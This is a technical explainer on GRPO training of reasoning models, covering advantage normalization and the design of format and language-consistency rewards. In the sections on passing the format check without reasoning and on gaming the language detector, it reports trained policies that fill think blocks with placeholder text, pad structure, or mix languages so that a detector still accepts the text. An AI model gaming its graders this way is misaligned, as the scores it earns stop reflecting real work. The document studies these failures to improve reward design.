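# Format, length and language-consistency rewards in GRPO training, and how advantage normalization changes their effect

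## What one GRPO training step computes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for large language models. It samples several answers from the model to the same question, scores them, and adjusts the model so that the better-scoring answers become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it again in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to train R1-Zero and R1, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

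This kind of training relies mainly on an accuracy reward, which is 1 if a rule-based check accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. Developers often add auxiliary rewards based on whether the output follows a required format, how long it is, and whether it keeps to one language. GRPO compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question, rescales the differences, and averages over the text. Each of these operations can change how a reward affects what the model learns.

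A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The term "policy" refers to the model as a source of outputs with probabilities. A response is one complete output for a question, including both the reasoning (the chain of thought) and the answer.

### From responses to advantages

A step starts with a question, such as a competition problem with a known numerical answer. The training code samples a group of G responses from the policy. Because sampling is random, some may be correct and others wrong. Rules then score each response. For R1-Zero's mathematics questions, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. A format reward of equal weight checked that the reasoning was between designated tags.

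GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, the number that says how strongly training makes the response more or less likely:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Group normalization subtracts the group's mean reward, $\mu$, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$. Suppose Group A contains eight responses to one question, two correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25. The population standard deviation, which averages the squared differences over all G responses, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so the two large positive advantages balance the six smaller negative ones.

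*ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents, defines the advantage with the same population formula but adds a small constant to the divisor. Code that divides the sum of squared differences by G − 1 instead of G would give +1.62 and −0.54, so the advantages can differ by about 7% between implementations on identical rewards.

Group B has eight responses to an easier question, all correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens. Under the accuracy reward alone, every score is 1 and the mean is 1, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for each response. The standard deviation is also zero, but the small constant prevents division by zero, and all eight advantages are zero. The same happens when all eight answers are wrong. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a weakness of GRPO because training stalls on any question whose sampled responses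 earn identical rewards.

A zero-variance group is one whose responses all receive the same total reward. A unanimous group is one whose answers are all correct or all wrong, whatever their auxiliary rewards. When accuracy is the only reward, the two terms describe the same groups. If we add a small bonus for brevity, Group B is still unanimous but now has eight different total rewards, so its advantages are no longer zero and depend only on length.

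Subtracting the mean reward makes training updates less noisy, though raw rewards of 0 and 1 would also work on average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard derivation. Whatever the model's weights, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so pushing all of them up by the same amount, each in proportion to its probability, has no net effect. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

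The group mean depends slightly on the response being scored, because it includes that response's reward, but this is harmless. In Group A, a correct response's reward exceeds the average of the other seven by 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and GRPO computes 7/8 of that difference, or 0.75. The factor of 7/8 is the same for every response, so it acts like a slightly smaller learning rate. Dividing by the standard deviation has no such derivation, and Liu and colleagues remove it in their variant, Dr. GRPO, arguing that it gives some questions more weight than others.

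Subtracting the mean also makes wrong answers count against the policy. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek compared GRPO with online rejection sampling, which reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones. GRPO did better on two benchmarks, and DeepSeek attributed this to its graded positive and negative weights. However, the GRPO run took its scores from a learned reward model and the rejection-sampling run took them from a rule, so the difference in scoring may explain part of the gap.

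### What the group replaced

GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO also uses advantages, but it usually computes them with a value model, a second network that learns to predict the remaining reward. For a language model, the value model makes a prediction at every token. The advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted.

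DeepSeek gave two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token, while usually only the last token of a response receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a difficulty specific to long reasoning. A model that revises its own work may later contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor basis for predicting the final reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline and needs no second network to compute it.

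*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that PPO training from human feedback holds in memory: the policy, a reference copy, a reward model and a value model. GRPO removes the value model, and rule-based scoring removes the reward model.

The evidence that GRPO also trains better models is weak. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, a setting that governs how PPO estimates advantages, was at its default of 0.95, but came close when λ was raised to 1.0. DeepSeek itself argues for GRPO on the grounds that PPO's value model and tuning require extra resources.

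Without a value model, GRPO loses PPO's ability to give each token its own advantage. It applies a single advantage $A_i$ to every token of a response, regardless of what each part contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) points out. With auxiliary rewards, this means that a response that beats its group only because it closed a tag properly gets the same upward push on every line of its algebra. Over many groups, these irrelevant pushes tend to cancel out because both good and bad algebra appear alongside properly closed tags, but they add noise to each step.

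In 2024, DeepSeek tried using a learned model to score each reasoning step, and this outperformed scoring only the outcome. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek instead used one rule-based score per response. It said it was concerned about reward hacking, where the policy finds outputs that score well with a learned judge without being good.

### From advantages to token probabilities

With the advantages in hand, the training code changes the model's weights so as to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

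$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of the i-th response in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability for token t of that response, divided by the probability under the older policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to raise this ratio above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. The KL term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

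Suppose the old policy sampled a token in one of Group A's correct responses with probability 0.30, and ε is 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest. With clipping, the objective improves as that probability rises to 0.36 and is flat beyond that. For a token in a wrong response with the same starting probability, the objective improves as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below that. The "min" makes clipping one-sided, so if updates elsewhere have lowered the probability of the correct response's token to 0.20, clipping does not apply and the full upward push remains.

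*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move the probability ratio outside the clipping range but does not bound the ratio itself. All tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one token can push another token's ratio outside that range.

The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Those policies were tiny networks, and the best ε for them may not suit a language model. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10. This puts the lower bound at −9, but a probability ratio can't be negative, so clipping never limits a decrease in probability. DeepSeek reports that lower values of ε remove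 the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values risk instability.

How much clipping matters also depends on how often the code reuses a batch. Before the first update the current and old policies are identical and every ratio is 1. If the code samples fresh responses after each update, clipping never comes into play, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives this as the default for its training library. DeepSeek did the same in 2024. The gradient then has a simple form, which *DeepSeekMath* derives in an appendix:

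$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big[A_i+\beta\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}-1\Big)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is token t of the i-th response, and each probability is conditional on the question and the preceding tokens. The factor at the far right is the direction of weight change that makes this token more likely. The value in square brackets scales that change, and a negative value reverses its direction. For a correct response in Group A, the bracketed value is 1.73 plus a correction from the KL term.

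The KL correction is small. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the correction is −0.5β, which is −0.02 at the β of 0.04 that DeepSeek used in 2024 and −0.0005 at R1-Zero's β of 0.001. In Group B the advantages are zero, so only the KL correction remains. If β is also zero, the group's 36,000 tokens of correct reasoning contribute nothing to the policy update.

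PPO training for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages, so each advantage reflects both. GRPO keeps the penalty outside the advantage, so group normalization never rescales it. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that PPO's per-token penalties add up over a response and may discourage long responses.

Many practitioners now leave out the KL term. Liu and colleagues argue that it serves to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is reliable, and that a rule-based check's reliability isn't limited to such a region. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for the open-source library verl, instead tells users to turn on the KL loss and gives it a default weight of 0.001. At that weight, the KL loss is unlikely to replace an auxiliary reward. DeepSeek trained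 R1-Zero with the same coefficient, and the model still mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, though DeepSeek further weakened the constraint by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

### R1-Zero's batch, and the choices left open

Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses. Responses were capped at 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. The 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek generated them in batches of 8,192 and split each batch into 16 mini-batches, one per update, so the last update in a batch used responses that the policy had generated fifteen updates earlier. In these later updates, the ratios move away from 1 and clipping can take effect.

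The name "GRPO" does not fix all the details. *DeepSeek-R1* prints an objective without the division by $L_i$ and with one probability ratio for the whole response, where *DeepSeekMath* has a ratio for every token. DeepSeek's remark about gradients cut off for individual tokens suggests that the code worked token by token all the same, but the printed formula does not settle it. Anyone who sets up a run has to decide at least the following:

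- Which rewards to use. R1-Zero had accuracy and format, and the R1 configuration that Hugging Face publishes for it passes exactly those two functions to the trainer. R1 itself added a score for keeping to one language.
- How to combine them. DeepSeek added the scores with equal weight and normalized the sum. Normalizing each reward within the group before adding is the main alternative.
- What to divide by after subtracting the mean: the group's standard deviation, as in the original formula, or nothing, as in Dr. GRPO.
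- How to average over tokens. The 2024 objective divides each response's sum by that response's own length, so a token in Group B's shortest response carries eight times the weight of one in its longest. verl's example scripts average over all tokens together, and TRL has also abandoned the per-response division.
- Which groups to drop. A group like B costs as much to generate as any other. The trainer can keep it, or discard it and sample another question in its place, and once there are auxiliary rewards that decision also determines whether unanimous groups get to teach format, length or language at all.

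## The format reward

R1-Zero is prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The format reward mainly concerns the first pair, the "think" tags. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the purpose is to keep the thought process separate so that people can read and analyse it.

The accuracy check also requires the answer to be in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box, because a response may contain dozens of other numbers. The checker in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) strips the tags, takes the last box, and matches nested braces so that it extracts fractions whole. It then passes the contents to Math-Verify, a library that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. For programming problems, the checker has to run the code, so Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) requires at least one code block labelled with its language.

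A response without think tags loses the format reward, but one without a boxed answer can also lose the accuracy reward, even if its last line states the right number.

### Writing the check

*SATQuest* (2025) includes two format reward functions adapted from Open-R1, Hugging Face's reproduction of R1. The first gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. The second searches for the whole pattern and gives a reward equal to the fraction of the response that the match covers, so any text before or after the tagged blocks lowers the score.

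Partial credit helps early in training. If all eight responses in a group miss the full pattern, an all-or-nothing check gives them all 0, and the policy learns nothing about format from that group. If each tag earns a quarter point, a response with three tags scores higher than one with two. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that counting tags was enough, without complex pattern matching. It did not check the order of the tags, because the models got it right anyway.

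Many templates end with the opening think tag, so that the model starts writing inside it. The response then lacks that tag, and a check that requires it will fail every response. For these templates, Lu and colleagues give a third of a point for each of the three remaining tags.

### Bonus, penalty and gate

The training code can add a bonus for good format or subtract a penalty for bad format. It can also withhold the accuracy reward from any response that fails the format check.

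R1-Zero's format reward is a bonus added to the accuracy reward with equal weight. DeepSeek does not print the values, but if each score is 0 or 1, as in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a wrong answer with the right tags and a right answer without them both earn a total of 1. *Structure Over Scale* breaks this tie by capping the bonus at 0.75, but it also deducts 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags. On a literal reading of its rules, a correct response without the closing think tag loses the whole bonus and scores 0.7 after the deduction, just below the 0.75 of a well-formatted wrong answer.

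A format penalty that is simply added to the accuracy reward has the same effect as a bonus of the same size. Scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure gives every response one point more than scoring 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Subtracting the group mean removes that point, so only the gap between the pass and failure scores matters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, gives the usual values as 1 for correct format and 0 or −1 otherwise, a gap of one or two points.

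A format penalty works differently from a bonus when it replaces the accuracy reward. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that gives −1 to any response that breaks the format, regardless of its answer. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for correct format and −1 for incorrect format, then +2 for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one that the parser cannot find. It grades the answer only if the format is correct, so a right answer in the wrong format presumably totals −3, compared with −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, includes a compliance score of −2 for an invalid format and at most 0.5 for a valid one.

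*Magistral* gives 0 to a response that fails any format rule and doesn't grade it further. A response that passes gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if its answer is correct. *R3S* (2026) uses the same totals of 0, 0.1 and 1, but to pass, a response must also be in the target language and have no degenerate repetition.

The table below applies these designs to a group of eight responses, two of each kind. "Badly formatted" responses lack the think tags, but a lenient parser could still read their answers. Each cell gives the reward and, in brackets, the advantage when the code adds the scores before applying GRPO's group normalization.

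| Design | Right, well formatted | Right, badly formatted | Wrong, well formatted | Wrong, badly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, lenient parser | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Bonus of 1, as in R1-Zero | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (0.00) | 1 (0.00) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Bonus of 0.75, no deductions | 1.75 (+1.40) | 1 (+0.20) | 0.75 (−0.20) | 0 (−1.40) |
| −1 in place of the accuracy reward | 1 (+1.51) | −1 (−0.90) | 0 (+0.30) | −1 (−0.90) |
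| Gate with 0.1 for format | 1 (+1.72) | 0 (−0.65) | 0.1 (−0.42) | 0 (−0.65) |

With the equal bonus, training neither raises nor lowers the probability of a correct answer without tags. The replacing penalty makes correct untagged answers less likely and wrong tagged answers more likely. The gate makes both kinds of answer less likely, but lowers the probability of the correct untagged ones more. These differences matter more when the policy often gives correct answers in the wrong format.

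For designs that treat all badly formatted responses alike, a short formula gives the balance between the two aims. Let α be the reward for a right answer in good format, β for a wrong answer in good format, and γ for bad format. The expected reward for a question, before normalization, is

$$\gamma+(\alpha-\beta)\,P(\text{right and well formatted})+(\beta-\gamma)\,P(\text{well formatted})$$

The gate in *Magistral* weights correctness against format at 0.9 to 0.1, the replacing penalty at 1 to 1, and Xie and colleagues' scheme at 3.5 to 2.5. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses rewards of this shape and concludes that the policy tends to exploit them on hard questions whose format is easy to follow. On these questions, the policy can do much more to raise its probability of following the format than its probability of answering correctly. When a group contains no correct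 answers, its rewards differ only by format, however small the weight on format is.

### How much of the early gain is formatting

A prompt template can eliminate most of a model's benchmark score before training starts. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, on five benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own mathematics template, and 0.0% with the R1 template. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 33.1%, 24.2% and 7.9% with the same three prompts. We cannot determine from these averages whether the models stopped solving the problems or the checker failed to extract their answers.

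Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen was pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question would resemble its training data more than an elaborate prompt would. But the R1 template helped Llama and DeepSeek base models, making them more likely to answer a question instead of merely continuing its text.

Reinforcement learning can recover the accuracy lost by using a template. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the three prompts, and with a suitable set of questions, accuracy reached about 40% in every case. The gain was about 32 points with the R1 template and 7 with the bare question, so roughly 25 of the 32 points were a recovery of accuracy lost by using the template.

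In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the accuracy reward and trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for correctly formatted mathematics and 0 otherwise, using no reference answers. They compared this with training on correctness. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, and the last column shows the format-only gain as a share of the correctness gain.

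| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral version) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |

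On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two runs were almost indistinguishable for the first 15 steps, which produced about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps. The Llama and Mistral results suggest that the Qwen pattern does not hold for every model. One of the three benchmarks has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two in the average score mean little.

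Some of this gain may come from reduced repetition rather than legibility. Xin and colleagues also saw the responses become much less repetitive in those first steps, and the training runs cut responses off at 3,072 tokens. A model that stops repeating itself can reach its answer before the cutoff, which improves its behaviour even though it involves no new mathematics.

Scoring the same responses twice, once with the strict parser used in training and once with a lenient one that accepts an answer anywhere, separates formatting from problem-solving. Both the starting model and later checkpoints need both scores. If the strict score rises from 30% to 55% and the lenient score from 45% to 58%, then 13 of the 25 points gained on the strict score are correct answers that the model did not produce before, and the other 12 are correct answers that it already produced in a form the strict parser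 rejected.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored a set of trained policies this way, searching for a number anywhere in the response as a fallback. Five policies trained on large combinations of reward functions gained 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points. One trained on three functions gained 9.2 points because it often put correct reasoning in the wrong tag. The first score alone would have greatly understated that policy's arithmetic ability.

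A lenient parser that accepts any number it finds will sometimes credit a wrong response that mentions the right number. It also can't recover answers that the model never wrote because the template disrupted its output. Accounting for those requires also testing the starting model with the prompt that suits it best, which for Qwen2.5-Math may be no template at all.

### Strict rewards and weak base models

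Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with GRPO and used two of them to compare two rewards. One reward scored only correctness, and the other gave −1 to any response that broke the format, for example by leaving the answer outside a box. With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote increasingly long responses early on without becoming more accurate, and then collapsed. With the correctness-only reward, its average benchmark score rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

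The table of advantages explains the Llama result fairly well. A model that rarely manages the format gives many of its right answers in the wrong form, and the penalty pushes those down along with the wrong ones. When every response in a group breaks the format, all the rewards are −1 and the model learns nothing from that group. The Qwen-2.5-7B result is harder to explain, because that model followed the format from the start, yet late in training it also lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues attribute both failures to restricted exploration, but they did not test that explanation separately.

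One recommendation is to keep answers verifiable and leave the rest of the response unconstrained. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a replication that used PPO, supports this. It had no format reward, but it extracted the answer from between the answer tags, so a response without tags scored 0. With a suitable prompt, the base model already produced the tags with high probability, and the accuracy reward alone soon made it use them consistently. *InftyThink+* (2026) omits the format reward for a related reason. It builds each new prompt from parsed parts of the last response, so a malformed response ends the attempt and receives little or no reward anyway.

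In contrast, a more recent experiment suggests that format rewards can help. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a mixture of 13 prompt templates, each with a matching format reward added to the accuracy reward. When they removed the format rewards but kept the templates, accuracy was consistently lower and training collapsed at about step 1,500, while the version with format rewards was still improving beyond step 2,000. Without format rewards, the model largely did not follow the format instructions and wrote free-form solutions throughout training.

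These results are compatible because the two papers tested different rewards. Zeng and colleagues tested a penalty that cancels the credit for a right answer, while Lu and colleagues tested a bonus of at most 1 that leaves that credit unchanged and is awarded mostly tag by tag. Lu and colleagues also trained on many formats at once, so their result does not show that a run with a single template needs a format reward. For a weak base model, the evidence favours a lenient parser with a modest added bonus, or no format reward, over a gate or a penalty that replaces the correctness reward. A gate is safer once most responses already pass the format check.

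Another option is to teach the format beforehand with worked examples, but this can lower final accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning, accuracy started higher but ended lower than when they started from the base model. More fine-tuning reduced the final accuracy further.

Switching models is sometimes the better way to fix format errors. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing blocks of Python code that broke their format. Changing the prompt and penalizing the code style did not fully stop this, so they chose another Qwen model.

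### Passing the check without reasoning

A pattern match can confirm that there is text between two tags, but not that the text is reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained a policy on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and recorded what it did under their early scoring rules. It skipped the think block or put its reasoning inside the answer tags. It guessed repeatedly, and returned to thinking after it had answered. Some responses filled the think block with the repeated question or the placeholder phrase "thinking process here". The run used REINFORCE++ rather than GRPO, but the loopholes are in the scoring rules, so a policy trained with GRPO could exploit them too.

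Xie and colleagues required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, and the answer to be in a form the parser could extract. They also required genuine reasoning in the think block, but they don't explain how a rule-based check recognizes it. They call the resulting reward "nearly unhackable". That may be true for their puzzles, where guessing the identities of several characters rarely succeeds, but it is a strong claim for a reward that only checks text patterns.

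Other projects block particular shortcuts. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* requires at least 100 characters of reasoning before it gives the format reward. *Structure Over Scale* deducts 0.6 for an empty think block, and 0.75 if the model goes on to write an imaginary user's next message. These rules catch the simplest shortcuts, but 100 characters of filler would still pass.

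Rewarding the amount of visible structure opens a larger loophole. The automated search in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* produced a reward function that gives 3 points for at least three separate lines in the think block, whether or not the answer is right. The paper calls this an obvious target for padding. Three of its five best-performing functions count structural features in a similar way, so a high rank in such a search isn't evidence that a function rewards reasoning.

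This kind of gaming cannot be detected from the format score, because a response that games the check gets full marks. Warning signs are a format score near its maximum while lenient accuracy does not improve, and think blocks that shrink towards the minimum the rule sets. Someone still has to read a sample of the responses, which is how Xie and colleagues compiled their list.

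## The language-consistency reward

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Its rewards depended on the answer and the tags but not on the language of the text between the tags, so switching languages carried no penalty. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing came from pretraining, because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

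$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{target-language words in the chain of thought}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

A chain of thought in which 950 of 1,000 words are in the target language scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards for both reasoning problems and general requests.

The supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), tests the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that shares R1's initial fine-tuning data. Language consistency gradually fell over about 5,000 training steps without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on mathematics was comparable in the two runs, and accuracy on coding was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer readable output.

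The plot of consistency spans only 0.86 to 1.00, so even the run without the reward stayed mostly in the target language. The experiment shows that removing a little language mixing barely reduces performance, but it is weak evidence about how much performance would drop if a model had to reason in a language it rarely uses.

### An all-or-nothing rule

In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called M-Thinker to think and answer in the question's language. They started from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 distillations, which usually reason in English even when the question is in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese or Thai. They ran langdetect, an open-source language-identification library, on both the thinking and the answer. The language score is 0 if the library finds only the question's language in both, and −1 otherwise.

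A response that fails the language or format check gets a total reward of −1. Other responses get 0 for a wrong answer and between 1 and 2 for a right one. The amount above 1 depends on a judge model, which compares the response's intermediate results with those in a correct English solution.

*LANG* (2026) uses a different all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. A group with no correct answers has zero reward variance, so the policy learns nothing about language from it. M-Thinker's reward of −1 still distinguishes between responses in such a group.

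The strict rule worked, but it lowered accuracy. After one round of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right language in 99.2% of responses in the five training languages, with 35.6% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language reward, the model answered the same questions entirely in English and reached 50.2% accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.2% after one round and 61.8% after a second, compared with 65.9% when trained on accuracy alone.

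They also tried a soft reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right language. The smaller model still used only English for those five languages. The weights may explain why. Let $p_E$ be the policy's accuracy when it reasons in English and $p_T$ its accuracy in the target language. Before normalization, the target language earns more on average only if

$$0.9\,p_T+0.1>0.9\,p_E,\quad\text{or}\quad p_E-p_T<\tfrac{1}{9}$$

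The bonus therefore makes up for an accuracy gap of at most 11 percentage points. On the smaller model, the gap was about 18 points in the runs without the judge reward, so English earned more reward. On the larger model, the gap was about 9 points, and the soft reward moved the model away from English for four of the five languages. The model stayed in English for Korean, where the gap was 13 points, but switched for Japanese despite a gap of 12, so the 11-point threshold is only approximate.

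R1's language reward carries much more weight. Raising the fraction of target-language words by 0.05 increases the total reward as long as accuracy falls by less than 5 percentage points. M-Thinker's rule favors the right language however much accuracy falls, because a wrong answer in the right language scores 0 and a correct answer in the wrong language scores −1.

None of these rewards can work if the policy never uses the target language, because then no response in a group is rewarded for using it. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning in a language only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial responses used it. At that rate, about 18% of groups of eight contain at least one such response.

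### Code, formulas and borrowed names

R1's formula does not define a word. DeepSeek describes the reward as a proportion of words, while *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* describes it as a proportion of tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the code needs a rule for dividing the text. It also needs a rule for text that belongs to no particular language.

Suppose a French user asks for a program that finds the shortest route between two towns. The table shows scores for three possible chains of thought, each with 200 "words" when split at spaces and each followed by a final answer in French.

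| Chain of thought | R1's fraction, counting everything | R1's fraction without code, formulas and names | M-Thinker's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 160 French words, 30 pieces of code and formulas, 10 names such as "Dijkstra" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0, or −1 if the detector takes the code for English |
| B: 180 French words and an English sentence of 20 words | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1, or 0 if the detector misses the sentence |
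| C: 100 French words and 100 English words | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1, if the detector reports both languages |

If everything in the response counts toward the score, A scores below B, even though a French programmer can read all of A. The policy could raise A's score by writing formulas out in words or by adding French filler, 200 words of which would raise it from 0.80 to 0.90.

M-Thinker's rule creates no such incentive to pad, but a single detector error can make a correct response lose all its credit. The rule also gives B and C the same score if the detector finds mixing in both, so the policy gets no credit for mixing less until it stops mixing.

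Removing code and formulas before scoring solves most of this problem, and a list of permitted names and technical terms could handle much of the rest. *ReasonXL* (2026) uses fastText, another language classifier, and excludes boxed answers when it scores the text after the reasoning. The reasoning counts for 60% of the language score and the text after it for 40%. The language score then enters the total reward with a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for accuracy. A language reward with a low weight can still have a large effect, because group normalization can enlarge small differences in language score.

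The final answer needs its own language check, which R1's formula does not provide. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two models that could reason in any language but had to answer in a specified one. On the hardest problems, the language consistency of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers fell below 90% in six of eight languages, and that of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's answers did so in seven.

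### Gaming the detector

A detector that assigns one language label to a long response can accept text that is hardly readable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, reproduced M-Thinker's training on newer Qwen models. One of the trained models correctly answered a probability question written in Thai, but its Thai sentences were full of Chinese and English words. Even so, langdetect classified the response as Thai with a probability above 0.9999.

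Wang and colleagues attribute the language mixing to the combination of rewards. The judge rewards reasoning that matches an English solution, so the policy uses English and Chinese, its stronger languages, and adds enough Thai to pass the language detector. A similar check on the whole response worked largely as intended when there was no judge.

Their alternative checks each line and raises the standard gradually. They first fine-tune the model on English reasoning in which they have translated 30% of the lines into the target language. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as follows:

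- The code strips out mathematics, runs langdetect on each line, and ignores lines that contained only mathematics. It then calculates the share of the remaining lines in the target language.
- A correct response scores 1.1 if this share reaches a threshold and 1 if it does not. A wrong answer scores 0.1. Bad format or heavy repetition scores 0.
- The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 steps, it rises by 10 points if at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses meet it, up to a maximum of 95%.

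If response B above has 12 lines and its English sentence takes one, its share is 92%. It would earn the bonus at a threshold of 90% but not one of 95%.

The table gives results on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The last column counts responses that are correct and have at least 90% of their lines in the target language.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Lines in target language (%) | Correct and consistent (%) |
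|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy reward only | 32.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| with a whole-response bonus of 0.1 | 26.8 | 93.3 | 20.2 |
| with M-Thinker's rewards | 35.2 | 86.4 | 23.4 |
| with the rising line threshold | 33.0 | 97.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy reward only | 40.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| with a whole-response bonus of 0.1 | 31.8 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| with M-Thinker's rewards | 38.8 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
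| with the rising line threshold | 38.3 | 97.6 | 37.1 |

The line-based method keeps nearly all the accuracy of the English-reasoning runs. Its advantage over M-Thinker depends on how strict the test is. When at least 80% of lines must be in the target language, M-Thinker scores 38.2% and the line-based method 37.9%. At 95%, M-Thinker scores 22.9% and the line-based method 34.3%. But the other runs started from different fine-tuning data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking lines.

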